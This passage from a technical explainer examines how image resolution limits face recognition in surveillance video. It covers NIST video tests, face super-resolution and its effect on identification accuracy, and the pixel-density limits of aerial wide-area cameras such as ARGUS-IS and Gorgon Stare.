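De Freitas Pereira and colleagues compared each surveillance picture with one passport-quality portrait. They used 44 of the people to set a single threshold for all distances, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, and measured the misses on 43 others.

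| Network | FNMR, close | FNMR, far |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0% | about 65% |
| AttentionNet | 4.7% | about 65% |
| ResNet-50, trained at Idiap | 1.4% | above 90% |
| FaceNet | 20.9% | above 90% |

ArcFace missed no matches at close range but missed about two thirds at the far distance, where faces are about 20 pixels high. The false match rate stayed close to its target, so the lost detail caused misses rather than extra false matches, as it did with shrunken mugshots. With 43 people and five cameras, there are about 215 same-person comparisons at each distance, so the 0% miss rate at close range is compatible with a true rate of 1% or 2%.

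The camera angle does not explain the lower accuracy at 4.2 m, because a camera above head height looks down more steeply on someone 1 m away. Poor alignment does not explain it either, because the researchers marked the eyes by hand. A system that has to find the eyes itself would probably do worse at that distance.

With the same lens, the face is 4.2 times as large at 1 m as at 4.2 m, or about 84 pixels high, with an interpupillary distance (IPD) of 26 pixels and a density of about 420 px/m. For these cameras and a strict threshold, the minimum density ArcFace needed was therefore above 100 px/m and no higher than about 420. Errors on shrunken faces also begin to rise at an IPD of about 26 pixels. At 100 px/m, ArcFace accepted about 35% of the right people, within the 23% to 44% that Pangelinan and colleagues found for mugshots shrunk to the same IPD. The networks and tests differ, so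 the agreement may be partly luck.

The evaluation dates from 2022, and newer networks may miss fewer people at the far distance. But they still receive the same few pixels, and a strict threshold affects them in the same way.

### How NIST tests recognition in video

NIST's Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE) tests complete recognition programs on footage, most of which their developers cannot access. Actors walk through airports, arenas and other places without attending to the cameras, often among passers-by. NIST runs the developers' compiled programs on its own computers, without graphics processors. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) describes the first round, which tested 36 algorithms from the research arms of 16 commercial suppliers. These were prototypes that the suppliers may not yet have been selling. The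 second round, in 2024, tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers, including NEC, Idemia, Innovatrics and Neurotechnology.

NIST records a miss only if all of the software's searches for an enrolled person in a clip fail. It does not score detection or tracking separately, but a person whose face the software never finds still counts as a miss.

To count false positives, NIST searches for people it knows are not in the gallery. In the 2015 footage, nobody knew how many passers-by the cameras had recorded, so NIST could only count the total false positives in each set of video. The 2024 round added clips with a known number of people, for which NIST can calculate an FPIR, the share of people in the clips who are not in the gallery but have at least one false match.

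Hom and colleagues used the older method to compare the two rounds on the same footage. The table gives the miss rate of the best algorithm on each dataset.

| Dataset | Cameras | Actors | Gallery size | Video (hours) | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 1 webcam | 250 | 48,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Luggage | 2 webcams | 375 | 4,800 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
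| Sports arena | 11 consumer | 50 | 480 | 133 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Concourse | 10 professional | 50 | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Public space | Professional and older models | 80 | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Video journalism | Television | 500 | 935 | 12 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The best algorithm on the concourse missed 5% of enrolled people while producing one false positive about every five hours. The arena test allowed many more false positives, about 1.5 an hour, and had only 480 people in the gallery. The false positive limit and gallery size matter as much as the miss rate. In 2015, the most accurate algorithm on the concourse missed 20% of the actors with 480 people in the gallery, 21% with 4,800 and 35% with 48,000, all at a limit of 10 false positives.

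The arena and the concourse had only 50 actors each, so they cover little of the variety in a real crowd. A miss rate of 0.00 means less than half a percent in the test, but with a few hundred actors the true rate could be 1% or 2%. The 2015 figure for the boarding gate is also uncertain, because Hom and colleagues give 9% for a gallery of 48,000, while Grother and colleagues give 9% for 4,800 and 18% for 48,000.

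A buyer cannot expect every product to match the best result. In 2015, algorithms from experienced developers missed between 20% and more than 90% of people filmed by professional ceiling cameras. Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm still mattered in 2024.

Their table comes from an April 2025 presentation, when they expected the public report later that year. In May 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), still gave the report's original date of late 2024 or early 2025 and had no link to it, so NIST appears not to have published the full results. The 2024 round also included drones and long-range cameras, where accuracy fell significantly at 650 m and beyond.

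### Camera position and people's behaviour

The 2015 round also measured how camera height affects accuracy. At a concession stand queue in the arena, Grother and colleagues compared cameras at 1.83 m and 2.44 m, the two ends of the range that OSAC recommends. NEC's algorithm missed 13% of people with the lower cameras and 15% with the higher ones, while 3M Cogent's missed 43% and 63%. An algorithm that is poor at recognising faces from above therefore loses much more accuracy from a high mounting than the pixel density would suggest.

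On a simulated passenger loading bridge, a display drew people's gaze towards the camera and a bottleneck slowed them down. The best algorithm missed only 6% of people there, with a gallery of 480 and 10 false positives. Grother and colleagues concluded that recognition essentially succeeds only when the camera has a clear line of sight to a face close enough to frontal. Some people's faces are never visible in this way, because they are looking at a phone or walking behind someone taller.

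### Why NIST's results are better than the academic ones

NIST's miss rates are far lower than those on QMUL-SurvFace, although its limit on false positives is much stricter. On the concourse in 2015, the most accurate algorithm reported more than 17,000 faces in about 20 hours of video, so the limit of 10 false positives was about 0.06% of faces. The limits on QMUL-SurvFace are 10% to 30%.

The number of pictures of each person is probably the most important difference. In TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace, each probe is one image. In FIVE, the software can choose the best frames or combine several, and one successful search is enough. Someone walking towards a camera from 4.2 m to 1 m, the longest and shortest distances in SCface, takes about 2.3 seconds, long enough for a camera running at 25 frames a second to record 57 pictures. ArcFace would fail to recognise the person in most of the first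 pictures but might well succeed in the last ones.

Trying several pictures of the same person helps even if the face stays small. If each of five pictures had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames share the same blur and head angle, so the gain is smaller. Each extra search also adds a chance of falsely matching a stranger.

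Having more frames does not make recognition accurate when all the footage is poor. One test on IJB-S, a set of 398 surveillance videos of 202 people, uses surveillance footage for both the gallery and the probes. Narayan and Patel's network, which leads on TinyFace, ranked the right person first in 44.8% of these searches and found 14.9% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 1%.

FIVE's faces are probably larger too, judging by the camera positions. The comparison of the two rounds does not list face sizes in pixels, but even a webcam with an image only 640 pixels wide and a 60° lens would give about 370 px/m at a gate where people pass 1.5 m away, three times the average in QMUL-SurvFace.

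The effect of gallery quality is less clear, but sharpness alone seems to add little. Most of FIVE's galleries are controlled portraits, while the gallery faces in TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace are as small as the probes. But when Cheng and colleagues matched small UCCS faces at an FPIR of 10%, CentreFace found 84.6% of enrolled people with sharp gallery pictures and 87.0% with small ones. In Luevano and colleagues' test on shrunken faces, a compact network trained on full-size faces was right on 78.9% of pairs with one sharp face and 78.3% of pairs with none.

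Including more head angles in the gallery can improve accuracy further. When Grother and colleagues enrolled two partly turned views of each person along with the frontal one, the share of actors missing from the top 10 candidates fell from 18% to 9% for one algorithm and from 19% to 10% for another. For the best algorithm, it fell only from 4% to 3%.

The developers who took part in FIVE may also have better training data than academic researchers, but NIST tests their programs as black boxes, so the results cannot show how much this contributes to accuracy.

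### What FIVE implies about pixels

FIVE does not provide a minimum pixel density, but it shows that the minimum depends on the software. The luggage footage came from webcams at a steep angle, and Grother and colleagues considered it typical of bank and shop cameras not installed for face recognition. In 2015, the best algorithm missed 45% of the people in it. In 2024, the best missed fewer than 1% on the same recordings, so a minimum density based on the 2015 result would have been higher than the task needed.

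Results on the video journalism set suggest that more pixels do not always reduce recognition errors. Television footage is usually well lit and sharp, yet this set had the highest miss rate in both rounds, even with fewer than 1,000 people in the gallery. Hom and colleagues attribute the difficulty to heads turned far to the side and to gallery pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. For such footage, a second camera at another angle, or more views of each person in the gallery, would probably help more than a higher pixel density.

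## Can software restore or make up for missing detail?

Software cannot recover detail that a single small image does not contain. On TinyFace, programs that sharpen and enlarge faces have lowered recognition accuracy. Several frames of the same person can add information if they differ in useful ways. Training recognition networks on low-quality images also helps, but the measured gains on real small faces are only a few percentage points.

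### Many faces fit one small image

Suppose one camera pixel covers an area that a sharper camera would record as a block of 2 by 2 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 255 for white. The camera pixel records the average of the four values. It records 100 if all four values are 100, but also if the left column is 40 and the right column is 160, or the reverse. Nearly 9 million different blocks average exactly 100.

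In a face, those blocks could be plain cheek, the edge of a nostril, or the same edge a little further to the side. In the entrance hall, where a pixel covers 4.2 mm, the swap moves the edge by about 2 mm, and recognition depends on differences of about that size. The problem grows quickly with enlargement. Software that enlarges a face from 16 to 128 pixels wide has to produce 64 pixels from each original pixel.

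Software that reconstructs a sharp face from a small one, usually called face super-resolution, relies on knowledge of what faces look like. For example, a face has two eyes at about the same height and a nose between them. This knowledge rules out most of the sharp images that could match the small one, but a great many people's faces still fit the same few pixels.

### How software produces a plausible face

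A super-resolution network learns from pairs of images, usually a sharp portrait and a copy shrunk by software. The simplest training objective is to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's pixels and those of the sharp portrait. If the dark-left and dark-right blocks are equally common, even grey is always wrong by 60 per pixel, a squared error of 3,600. Choosing one of the two patterns is right half the time and wrong by 120 per pixel the other half, an average squared error of 7,200. Training therefore favours a blurred average that matches neither face.

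Generative models are meant to produce images that look real, so they choose one pattern and show it sharply. Dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, describe how the current type, the diffusion model, works. In training, the program adds random noise to a sharp portrait x₀, which gives a noisy image x_t, and the network s learns to estimate the noise. In its basic form, training minimises the average of

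λ(t) · ‖s(x_t, y, t) + (x_t − x₀) / v(t)‖²

where y is the shrunken portrait, v(t) is the variance of the noise at step t, and λ(t) is a weight. To enlarge a new face, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in 2,000 small steps, using the small face as a guide.

This objective does not measure whether the result would match other photographs of the same person. A different random starting point also produces a somewhat different face from the same small image. Dos Santos and colleagues reduce this variation by generating two faces and averaging them. In their examples, the widely used generative program GFPGAN changed a person's apparent age, and their own method lost or smeared some people's glasses.

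*Robust ID-Specific Face Restoration via Alignment Learning* (2025) likewise attributes uncertainty about identity to unclear input images and randomness in the generation process. Its method also gives the model a clear photograph of the person. This makes sense for restoring an old picture of someone known. In an investigation, using a photograph of the suspect would add the suspect's features to the image, so a later match would not be evidence that the suspect was the person filmed.

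### Recognition before and after enhancement

Measures of image quality can improve while recognition gets worse. Dos Santos and colleagues tested this on 450 surveillance pictures of 90 people from the Quis-Campi dataset, after shrinking the pictures eightfold. GFPGAN brought the images closer to the originals on LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look (0.26 instead of 0.32; lower is better), but the share of searches that put the right person first fell from 31.1% to 17.8%.

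Super-resolution also lowered recognition accuracy in tests on TinyFace. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues ran faces through three general super-resolution networks before passing them to the recogniser CentreFace, and all three lowered its accuracy. In 2026, Luevano and colleagues trained their network with a better objective, which penalised both pixel errors and any difference between the recogniser's embeddings of the enlarged face and of the sharp original. The enlarged faces looked plausible, but accuracy was 16 to 19 points lower than with simple resizing.

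*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (Das, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four enhancement networks on 1,581 face images from an indoor 8-megapixel dome camera. Two raised accuracy slightly and two lowered it. All four did better after further training on portraits with artificially added blur, compression and noise.

| Faces | Recogniser | Enhancement | Rank-1 without | Rank-1 with | Source |
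|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyFace | CentreFace | Three general networks | 32.1% | 26.0–29.4% | Cheng and colleagues |
| TinyFace | EdgeFace-S, compact | Network trained to preserve identity | 59.7% | 44.0% | Luevano and colleagues |
| TinyFace | EdgeFace-base, larger | Network trained to preserve identity | 71.1% | 52.2% | Luevano and colleagues |
| Indoor camera | Inception-ResNet-v1 | Four networks as published | 62.6% | 57.7–64.8% | Das and colleagues |
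| Indoor camera | Inception-ResNet-v1 | The same four after further training | 62.6% | 59.2–70.1% | Das and colleagues |
| Quis-Campi, shrunk eightfold | AdaFace | GFPGAN | 31.1% | 17.8% | dos Santos and colleagues |
| Quis-Campi, shrunk eightfold | AdaFace | SDE-SR, a diffusion model | 31.1% | 47.1% | dos Santos and colleagues |

The large gain in the last row comes from faces that software had shrunk, so it probably overstates the benefit for real small faces. The gain on the indoor camera is better evidence, because the images came straight from the camera, but the best figure may be too high because some people may be in both the training and test sets. Das and colleagues say that they kept the people in the two sets separate, but they count 130 people in the test set and 223 folders in the training set, out of 223 people in all.

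After further training on real poor-quality images, none of the four networks did appreciably better than no enhancement, and one, PiSA-SR, fell to 3.2%. Das and colleagues had taken the portraits on separate occasions from the poor images, so each pair did not line up pixel by pixel and the networks had no correct target to learn from.

Enhancement probably helps most when the recogniser was trained on few low-quality images, because it makes the face look more like the training photographs. But a recogniser trained on millions of varied faces has already learned much of the same general information as the enhancement network, and invented detail can mislead it. Luevano and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any enhancement method with a strong recogniser that is given the resized face without enhancement.

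Enhancement also helps least on the smallest faces. Li and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues found a benefit for faces larger than 32 by 32 pixels, but that some methods did little at 8 by 8. Training the enhancer and the recogniser together avoids part of the damage. Cheng and colleagues' recogniser scored 26.0% on TinyFace with a separately trained enhancer and 36.1% when they trained the two together. Adding real small faces to the joint training raised the score to 44.8%.

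A higher similarity score for enhanced faces is weaker evidence that enhancement helps recognition than a search result is. *FADPNet* (2025) reports that its enhanced SCface images were more similar to portraits of the same people than images enhanced by rival methods were. A method that makes every face more typical could also raise the similarity to strangers' portraits, so the test has to include those portraits too.

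### What several frames can add

A second frame can contain detail that the first one missed, because a moving face lands in a different position on the pixel grid. The table shows a row of four brightness values at a finer scale than the camera's pixels. In the first frame, one camera pixel averages the left pair and another averages the right pair. In the second, the face has moved half a camera pixel, so one pixel averages the middle pair.

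| Fine detail in the scene | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 40, 160 | 100, 100 | 70 |
| 40, 160, 40, 160 | 100, 100 | 100 |

The first frame cannot separate any of the three strips. The second frame shows the dark detail in the middle strip. With enough different shifts, software can reconstruct a finer image, but it has to estimate each shift to a fraction of a pixel, which is difficult when the person is also turning their head or talking.

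The bottom strip looks the same in both frames. One light stripe and one dark stripe together are exactly as wide as a camera pixel, so each pixel averages 100 wherever it falls, and no number of frames will reveal the stripes. Lens blur also removes larger details before the light reaches the sensor. Video compression removes others afterwards. To save data, it often builds a frame from shifted pieces of earlier ones and discards small differences, so ten compressed frames may hold little more detail than one.

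Extra frames also reduce noise. If the noise is independent in each frame, averaging N aligned frames divides it by √N, so four frames halve it. Averaging does not remove blur or compression errors that are the same in every frame.

The simplest way to use several frames is to choose the best one, which the programs in NIST's video tests can do. When someone walks towards the camera, a later frame can contain detail that no processing could extract from the earlier ones.

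Dos Santos and colleagues combined embeddings instead of pixels, which avoids aligning the frames. Their program averages the embeddings of several small pictures of one person. A small network, trained to bring the result close to the embedding of sharp pictures, then corrects the average. They found that averaging worked better than taking the largest value at each position, which emphasised noise. On shrunken celebrity photographs, the mean similarity to the right person's sharp photograph was 0.16 for the plain average and 0.35 after the correction.

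They then gave the combined embedding to their diffusion model as an extra guide. With at least eight extra pictures of each celebrity, rank-1 accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 45.6% for SDE-SR, which uses one picture. With five pictures per person from Quis-Campi, the method got 235 of 450 searches right (52.2%), compared with 212 (47.1%) for SDE-SR. Two simpler versions of the method that used the plain average got 218 and 228 right, so part of the gain may be chance.

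The celebrity photographs were taken on different occasions, so they add more information than neighbouring video frames, which probably explains the larger gain. The result tables also omit a search using only the combined embedding, so they don't show whether generating a face improved the results beyond combining the pictures.

### Recognisers trained on poor images

A recogniser can learn to cope with poor images without an enhancement step. The simplest method is to include degraded photographs in its training. In Luevano and colleagues' comparison of shrunken training faces, training at 56 pixels raised rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace from 59.7% to 61.4%. Accuracy on good photographs also rose slightly, from 96.5% to 97.2% on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal and side views.

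A version of the network built only for faces 32 pixels wide was slightly better than the ordinary one on TinyFace but much worse on good photographs. Its accuracy was 81.0% on CFP-FP and 75.2% on AgeDB, whose pairs show people at different ages. The ordinary network reached 94.4% on AgeDB. Training on degraded images did not consistently narrow the differences between ethnic groups. With sharp test images, the network trained at 56 pixels wrongly matched 1.10% of pairs of different African people and 0.03% of pairs of different Caucasian people.

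Another approach changes how strictly training treats each photograph. The network learns a reference point, or class centre, for each person in the training set and moves that person's embeddings towards it. A margin makes this task harder in training than in use. With a margin of 0.4, a photograph whose cosine similarity to its own centre is 0.6 counts as 0.2, so training keeps moving it closer. This is harmful when a face has no usable detail, because the network can only learn accidental features such as the background.

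MagFace and AdaFace therefore vary the margin with image quality, which they estimate from the length of the embedding before scaling. Dilaver and Riggan found that this length had a correlation of only 0.10 with a separate quality score over 1,000 images. They instead compared each embedding's similarity to its own centre with its similarity to the nearest other centres, which raised the correlation with the quality score to about 0.5. When they trained on poor images, the margin ranged from 0 for the most ambiguous faces to 0.8 for the clearest.

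Dilaver and Riggan also trained the same network from scratch with each type of margin. On TinyFace, the two fixed margins, MagFace and AdaFace all scored between 59.8% and 60.1%, while their own margin scored 55.3%. Their margin did better on IJB-C, a mixed-quality dataset, at very strict thresholds. In this comparison, margins that depend on quality gave no advantage on small faces.

Their next experiment compared two ways to adapt a good network to poor images. Retraining all 116 million parameters on small faces raised TinyFace accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 75.1%, and damaged recognition of better images. At an FMR of 0.01%, the retrained network accepted 91.2% of same-person pairs in IJB-C. Their 76.0% on TinyFace came instead from an adapter, a small added module with about 200,000 parameters, which left the original network fixed. With the adapter, the network accepted 96.4% of the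 IJB-C pairs at the same FMR. On QMUL-SurvFace, at an FPIR of 30%, adapters raised the share of enrolled people found from 10.7% to about 14%.

Dilaver and Riggan also used an automatic quality score to control the adapter. An image scoring 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 receives a tenth of the adapter's correction, and one scoring 0.1 receives nine tenths. This raised accuracy on AgeDB from 96.1% to 97.2%. One system can therefore handle both portraits and surveillance faces.

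Luevano and colleagues trained a network on shrunken faces to imitate the embeddings of the full-size originals, a method called distillation. This gives the network guidance that the small images alone could not provide. Distillation needs a sharp and a poor version of the same picture. Surveillance footage almost never supplies both, so researchers make the poor version by shrinking the sharp one. This probably explains why the gains on shrunken faces did not carry over to TinyFace.

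### Rejecting poor faces before the search

A system can also skip face images that are too poor to search with. Quality software gives each face a score that should predict how useful it is for recognition, and the system discards faces that score below a chosen value. Li and colleagues describe a test by Kim and colleagues in which discarding low-scoring faces raised the recognition rate on a standard dataset, FRGC 2.0, from 90% to 95%.

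Such figures can hide a loss because they leave out the rejected faces. Suppose a system searches for 1,000 faces of enrolled people and recognises 900. A quality filter then rejects 70 faces, of which the system would have recognised 15 and missed 55. The recognition rate rises from 90% to 95% (885 of the remaining 930), but the system recognises 15 fewer faces.

In return, filtering out poor images gives the operator fewer false matches, but how many fewer depends on the threshold. A strict threshold already rejects most poor images of strangers, so filtering prevents few errors. The benefit is much larger if the operator has lowered the threshold for small faces, as in the mugshot tests with a tuned threshold, or if the system always returns its best candidate.

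Rejecting a blurred image does the least harm in video, because the software can wait for a better frame of the same person. If it rejects a single still, it has no other image to search with.

NIST tests how well image-quality software measures particular defects. For resolution, Yang and colleagues blurred mugshots by known amounts and compared each program's resolution score with the blur. They expressed blur relative to face size as B = σ / IPD, where σ is the width of the blur and IPD is the distance between the eyes, both in pixels. A 2-pixel blur gives B = 0.011 on a portrait with 188 pixels between the eyes. On the entrance hall face, with 15 pixels between the eyes, the same blur gives 0.13, which is in the most blurred of NIST's eight groups.

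A perfect program's score would always fall as blur increased, giving a rank correlation of −1. The best program reached −0.96, and several others were between −0.8 and −0.95. Software also measured JPEG compression well, with correlations as strong as −0.97. Most programs returned a resolution score for nearly all of the most heavily blurred mugshots, so a blurred face may still pass the detection step.

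These correlations show how well a program ranks images by blur, but not how many misses a given cut-off would prevent. NIST separately compares an overall quality score with the miss rates of 15 recognition algorithms. It also warns that a cut-off on a quality measure could reject people from some demographic groups more often than others.

Real blur was harder to measure than artificial blur. On outdoor video frames blurred by air turbulence, Neurotechnology's newest program had a correlation of −0.90, but many others did much worse. Idemia's newest program scored −0.82 on the blurred mugshots but +0.33 on the outdoor frames, so it tended to give higher resolution scores to the more turbulent images. An agency that chooses a cut-off using artificially blurred portraits therefore needs to check it on footage from its own cameras.

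## How do aerial cameras trade field of view against resolution?

An aerial camera spreads a fixed number of pixels over the ground, so it can film a whole city coarsely or a small part of it in detail. ARGUS-IS, a US military camera with 1.84 billion pixels, covers about 41 km² when each pixel spans 15 cm of ground, which makes a face about one pixel wide. At 250 px/m, where a face is 40 pixels wide, the same camera covers the area of about four football pitches. When Baltimore police filmed their city from the air in 2020, they could track people only as dots and needed cameras on the ground to identify them.

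### Altitude, focal length and ground sample distance

The ground sample distance (GSD) follows from two triangles that meet at the lens. One has the aircraft's altitude as its height and the strip of ground under one pixel as its base. The other, inside the camera, has the focal length as its height and the width of one pixel on the sensor, the pixel pitch, as its base. The triangles have the same shape, so

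GSD = altitude × pixel pitch / focal length

At 5,300 m, a camera with 2.5-micrometre pixels and an 88 mm lens has a GSD of 15 cm. To reach 4 mm, or 250 px/m, the aircraft would have to descend to 141 m or carry a lens with a focal length of 3.3 m. Reaching it by shrinking the pixels alone would require an impractically small pixel width of 0.07 micrometres, about an eighth of the wavelength of green light.

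All of these changes reduce the area of ground in the image. A camera with N pixels covers an area of N × GSD², so halving the GSD cuts the area to a quarter. Going from 15 cm to 4 mm divides the GSD by 37.5 and the area by about 1,400. To halve the GSD over the same area, a camera needs four times as many pixels.

A small drone can fly close to people, but its camera has few pixels. A frame 3840 pixels wide reaches 250 px/m only when it covers a width of about 15 m, which with a 70° lens means flying 11 m from the person. The VisDrone images were taken from heights of 30 to 100 m. Looking straight down from those heights, the same camera would give 91 to 27 px/m, and a face's width would span 15 to 4 pixels. A lens with a 9° view would restore 250 px/m at 100 m, but the picture would again be only 15 m wide.

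### Slant range and foreshortening

To see a face, an aerial camera has to look from the side, which increases its distance from the person. If the camera is at height H above the face and looks down at a pitch angle φ below the horizontal, the distance to a person in the middle of the frame, called the slant range, is H / sin φ. The slant range replaces the altitude in the GSD formula.

Tilt also foreshortens an upright face. The face's width in pixels depends only on the slant range, but its height shrinks by a further factor of cos φ. The table shows both effects for the same 3840-pixel camera with a 70° lens, 30 m above the person, assuming the face is a flat upright surface 16 cm wide and 20 cm high.

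| Pitch angle | Slant range (m) | Density (px/m) | Face width (px) | Face height (px) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 30 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| 60° | 35 | 79 | 13 | 8 |
| 45° | 42 | 65 | 10 | 9 |
| 30° | 60 | 46 | 7 | 8 |
| 15° | 116 | 24 | 4 | 5 |

A face covers the most pixels at a pitch of about 55°, but it then appears at only 57% of its full height, and on a real head the hair and brow hide part of it. A nearly frontal view at 15° has a quarter of the pixel density of a view straight down. To film a face from that angle at 250 px/m, the drone would have to fly less than 3 m above the person's head.

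Each pixel covers 1 / sin φ times as much ground along the line of sight as it does from side to side, which is twice as much at 30°. A single GSD for a tilted camera is therefore ambiguous unless the manufacturer states which direction it applies to.

### What ARGUS-IS covers

Wide-area motion imagery is airborne video that covers many square kilometres at once, usually at a few frames a second. The best documented example is ARGUS-IS, which BAE Systems built for the US defence research agency DARPA. Its designers describe it in *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, a paper written before its first flight.

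The ARGUS-IS sensor has 368 chips of 5 megapixels each, or 1.84 gigapixels in all. According to Silicon Chip's *The Amazing ARGUS-IS Surveillance System* (2014), the pixels of such a chip do not reach its edges, so chips mounted side by side leave gaps in the picture. The sensor therefore divides its chips among four sets of optics, 92 to each, so that chips behind one set can cover the gaps left by those behind another. Software on the aircraft joins the images.

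The designers wanted to distinguish and track people and vehicles over tens of square kilometres. At a GSD of 15 cm, one square kilometre requires 44 million pixels, so 1.84 gigapixels cover about 41 km². The table extends the calculation to smaller GSDs.

| GSD | Density (px/m) | Face width (px) | Pixels for 1 km² | Area that 1.84 gigapixels cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 cm | 4.3 | 0.7 | 18 million | 100 km² |
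| 15 cm | 6.7 | 1.1 | 44 million | 41 km² |
| 4 cm | 25 | 4 | 625 million | 2.9 km² |
| 8 mm | 125 | 20 | 15.6 billion | 0.12 km² |
| 4 mm | 250 | 40 | 62.5 billion | 0.03 km² |
| 1 mm | 1000 | 160 | 1 trillion | 0.002 km² |

At 15 cm per pixel, a person's shoulders are about three pixels across, which is enough to follow a moving person but not to describe one. At 1000 px/m, the lower bound in OSAC's guidance for live face recognition, the camera would cover a square 43 m on each side.

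Published figures for the area ARGUS-IS covers differ by a factor of 2.5. Stanley (2013), in *Drone ‘Nightmare Scenario’ Now Has A Name*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives 15 square miles (39 km²). This agrees with the calculation at 15 cm, allowing for the area lost where neighbouring chips overlap. The ACLU's *Report Details Government’s Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams* quotes a 2011 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that gives 100 km². Nguyen and colleagues give the same area, 10 by 10 km, at a GSD of 15 cm and an altitude of 7,000 m.

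The last combination is impossible, because covering 100 km² at a GSD of 15 cm takes 4.4 gigapixels and the camera has 1.84. With 1.84 gigapixels, it would cover 100 km² at a GSD of about 23 cm. If the camera reaches 15 cm from 5,300 m, the altitude in Silicon Chip's article, it would reach 23 cm from about 8,200 m. At 7,000 m it would have a GSD of 20 cm and cover 72 km². Both coverage figures can therefore be right for different flights, but only the smaller one is possible at 15 cm.

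The Livermore report also suggested that, with sharp enough imagery, a user "could one day zoom in on an individual face" in a crowded city. Covering 100 km² at 250 px/m would take 6.25 trillion pixels, or about 3,400 cameras like ARGUS-IS. Even then, the camera would look down steeply on most people. From 5,300 m, a camera pointing straight down at a 41 km² square sees people in the corners at a pitch of 49° and everyone else at a steeper angle.

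### Gorgon Stare

Gorgon Stare is a wide-area surveillance system that the US Air Force flies on MQ-9 Reaper drones. Its second version went to Afghanistan in 2014 with four times the coverage and twice the resolution of the first, according to a release from the manufacturer, Sierra Nevada Corporation, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. If "twice the resolution" means half the ground sample distance (GSD), the second version needed 16 times as many pixels.

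The manufacturer, Sierra Nevada Corporation, currently lists 8.1 gigapixels for visible light, 4.4 times as many as ARGUS-IS, and 180 megapixels for infrared. It says this is more than any other wide-area system in service, but does not state whether the 8.1 gigapixels make up a single frame. If they do, the camera could cover the 41 km² of the ARGUS-IS example at a GSD of 7 cm, with faces about two pixels wide. That is only twice as many pixels per metre as ARGUS-IS over the same area. At 250 px/m, the camera would cover 0.13 km². The infrared camera would have a GSD of 48 cm over the 41 km², so a person would be about one pixel.

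The manufacturer says that a higher, wider orbit covers more area but increases the ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground each pixel covers. It also says that an upgrade begun in 2021, with the new configuration planned for 2023, puts the equipment into one pod instead of two, adds a faster processor for detection and tracking software, and collects visible and infrared images at the same time so that the system can follow objects through shadows. Its claims include no detection rates or tracking errors.

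Air Force Colonel Brandon Baker said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorgon Stare, Sentinel, and MQ-X* that Gorgon Stare had "solved a unique problem" in Afghanistan but might not suit the service's needs more broadly.

### Diffraction and movement

More pixels help only if the lens can deliver the detail. Diffraction, the spreading of light by the lens opening, merges two points at distance R when they are closer together than about

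1.22 × λ × R / D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the lens opening. For green light, separating points 15 cm apart from 5,300 m takes an opening of only 24 mm. Separating points 4 mm apart from 6 km takes about 1 m, the size of a large telescope's mirror, and 1 mm takes 4 m. A small drone 100 m away needs only 17 mm for 4 mm detail, so for small drones the pixel count and the viewing angle usually matter more than diffraction.

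Air turbulence affects a camera far overhead less than one looking the same distance along the ground, because the most turbulent air is near the ground, far from the overhead camera's lens.

Blur from the aircraft's movement is also a problem at high pixel densities. At 50 m/s, an aircraft moves 5 cm during a 1/1000 s exposure, which is a third of a pixel at a GSD of 15 cm and more than 12 pixels at 4 mm. A mount that turns the camera to follow the ground can cancel most of this motion, but it has to be about 37 times as precise at the finer GSD.

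### The data link

A wide-area camera produces far more data than an aircraft can send by radio. At 12 frames a second and 24 bits per pixel, a 1.84-gigapixel camera produces 530 gigabits a second, or 4 terabytes a minute. This agrees with the "several terabytes of data per minute" in the Livermore report. The designers of ARGUS-IS planned for a radio link of 274 megabits a second, about 1/1,900 of the 530 gigabits.

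The aircraft therefore sends only the parts of the picture that operators ask for. The design provides at least 65 video windows of 640 by 480 pixels at 12 frames a second, which together contain 20 million pixels, about 1% of the sensor. The link can carry roughly 1.1 bits per pixel, so the aircraft has to compress the images about twentyfold. At a GSD of 15 cm, each window covers 96 by 72 m, and all 65 cover 0.45 km² of the 41 km² in view.

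An operator chooses windows on a map and can fix one to a place or have it follow a target. A window can also show a wider area at lower resolution. The aircraft also sends small pictures of vehicle-sized moving objects from anywhere in the field of view. It does not do this for people on foot, so operators see them only inside a window.

Stanley writes that the whole picture goes to the ground and into storage, but the planned link could not have carried it. Livermore's Persistics software was meant to compress such video a thousandfold, which would still leave 530 megabits a second, nearly twice the link's capacity.

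Later systems do more of the analysis on the aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multi-Aperture Sparse Imager Video System* describes an 880-megapixel camera with an onboard processor that detects and tracks vehicles and stores their tracks in a database, because there can be too much imagery for analysts to assess in time. In July 2026, Sapient Perception announced a similar approach for high-altitude platforms, with "10K" sensors and onboard processing that reduces the load on the data link, according to sUAS News' *Sapient Perception Goes Stratospheric* (2026). If 10K means about 10,000 pixels across, an image would cover a width of 1.5 km at a GSD of 15 cm, or 40 m at 250 px/m.

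Onboard analysis saves bandwidth, but if the software misses a person and the aircraft does not store the full imagery, nobody on the ground can catch the error later.

### Directing a narrow camera from a wide one

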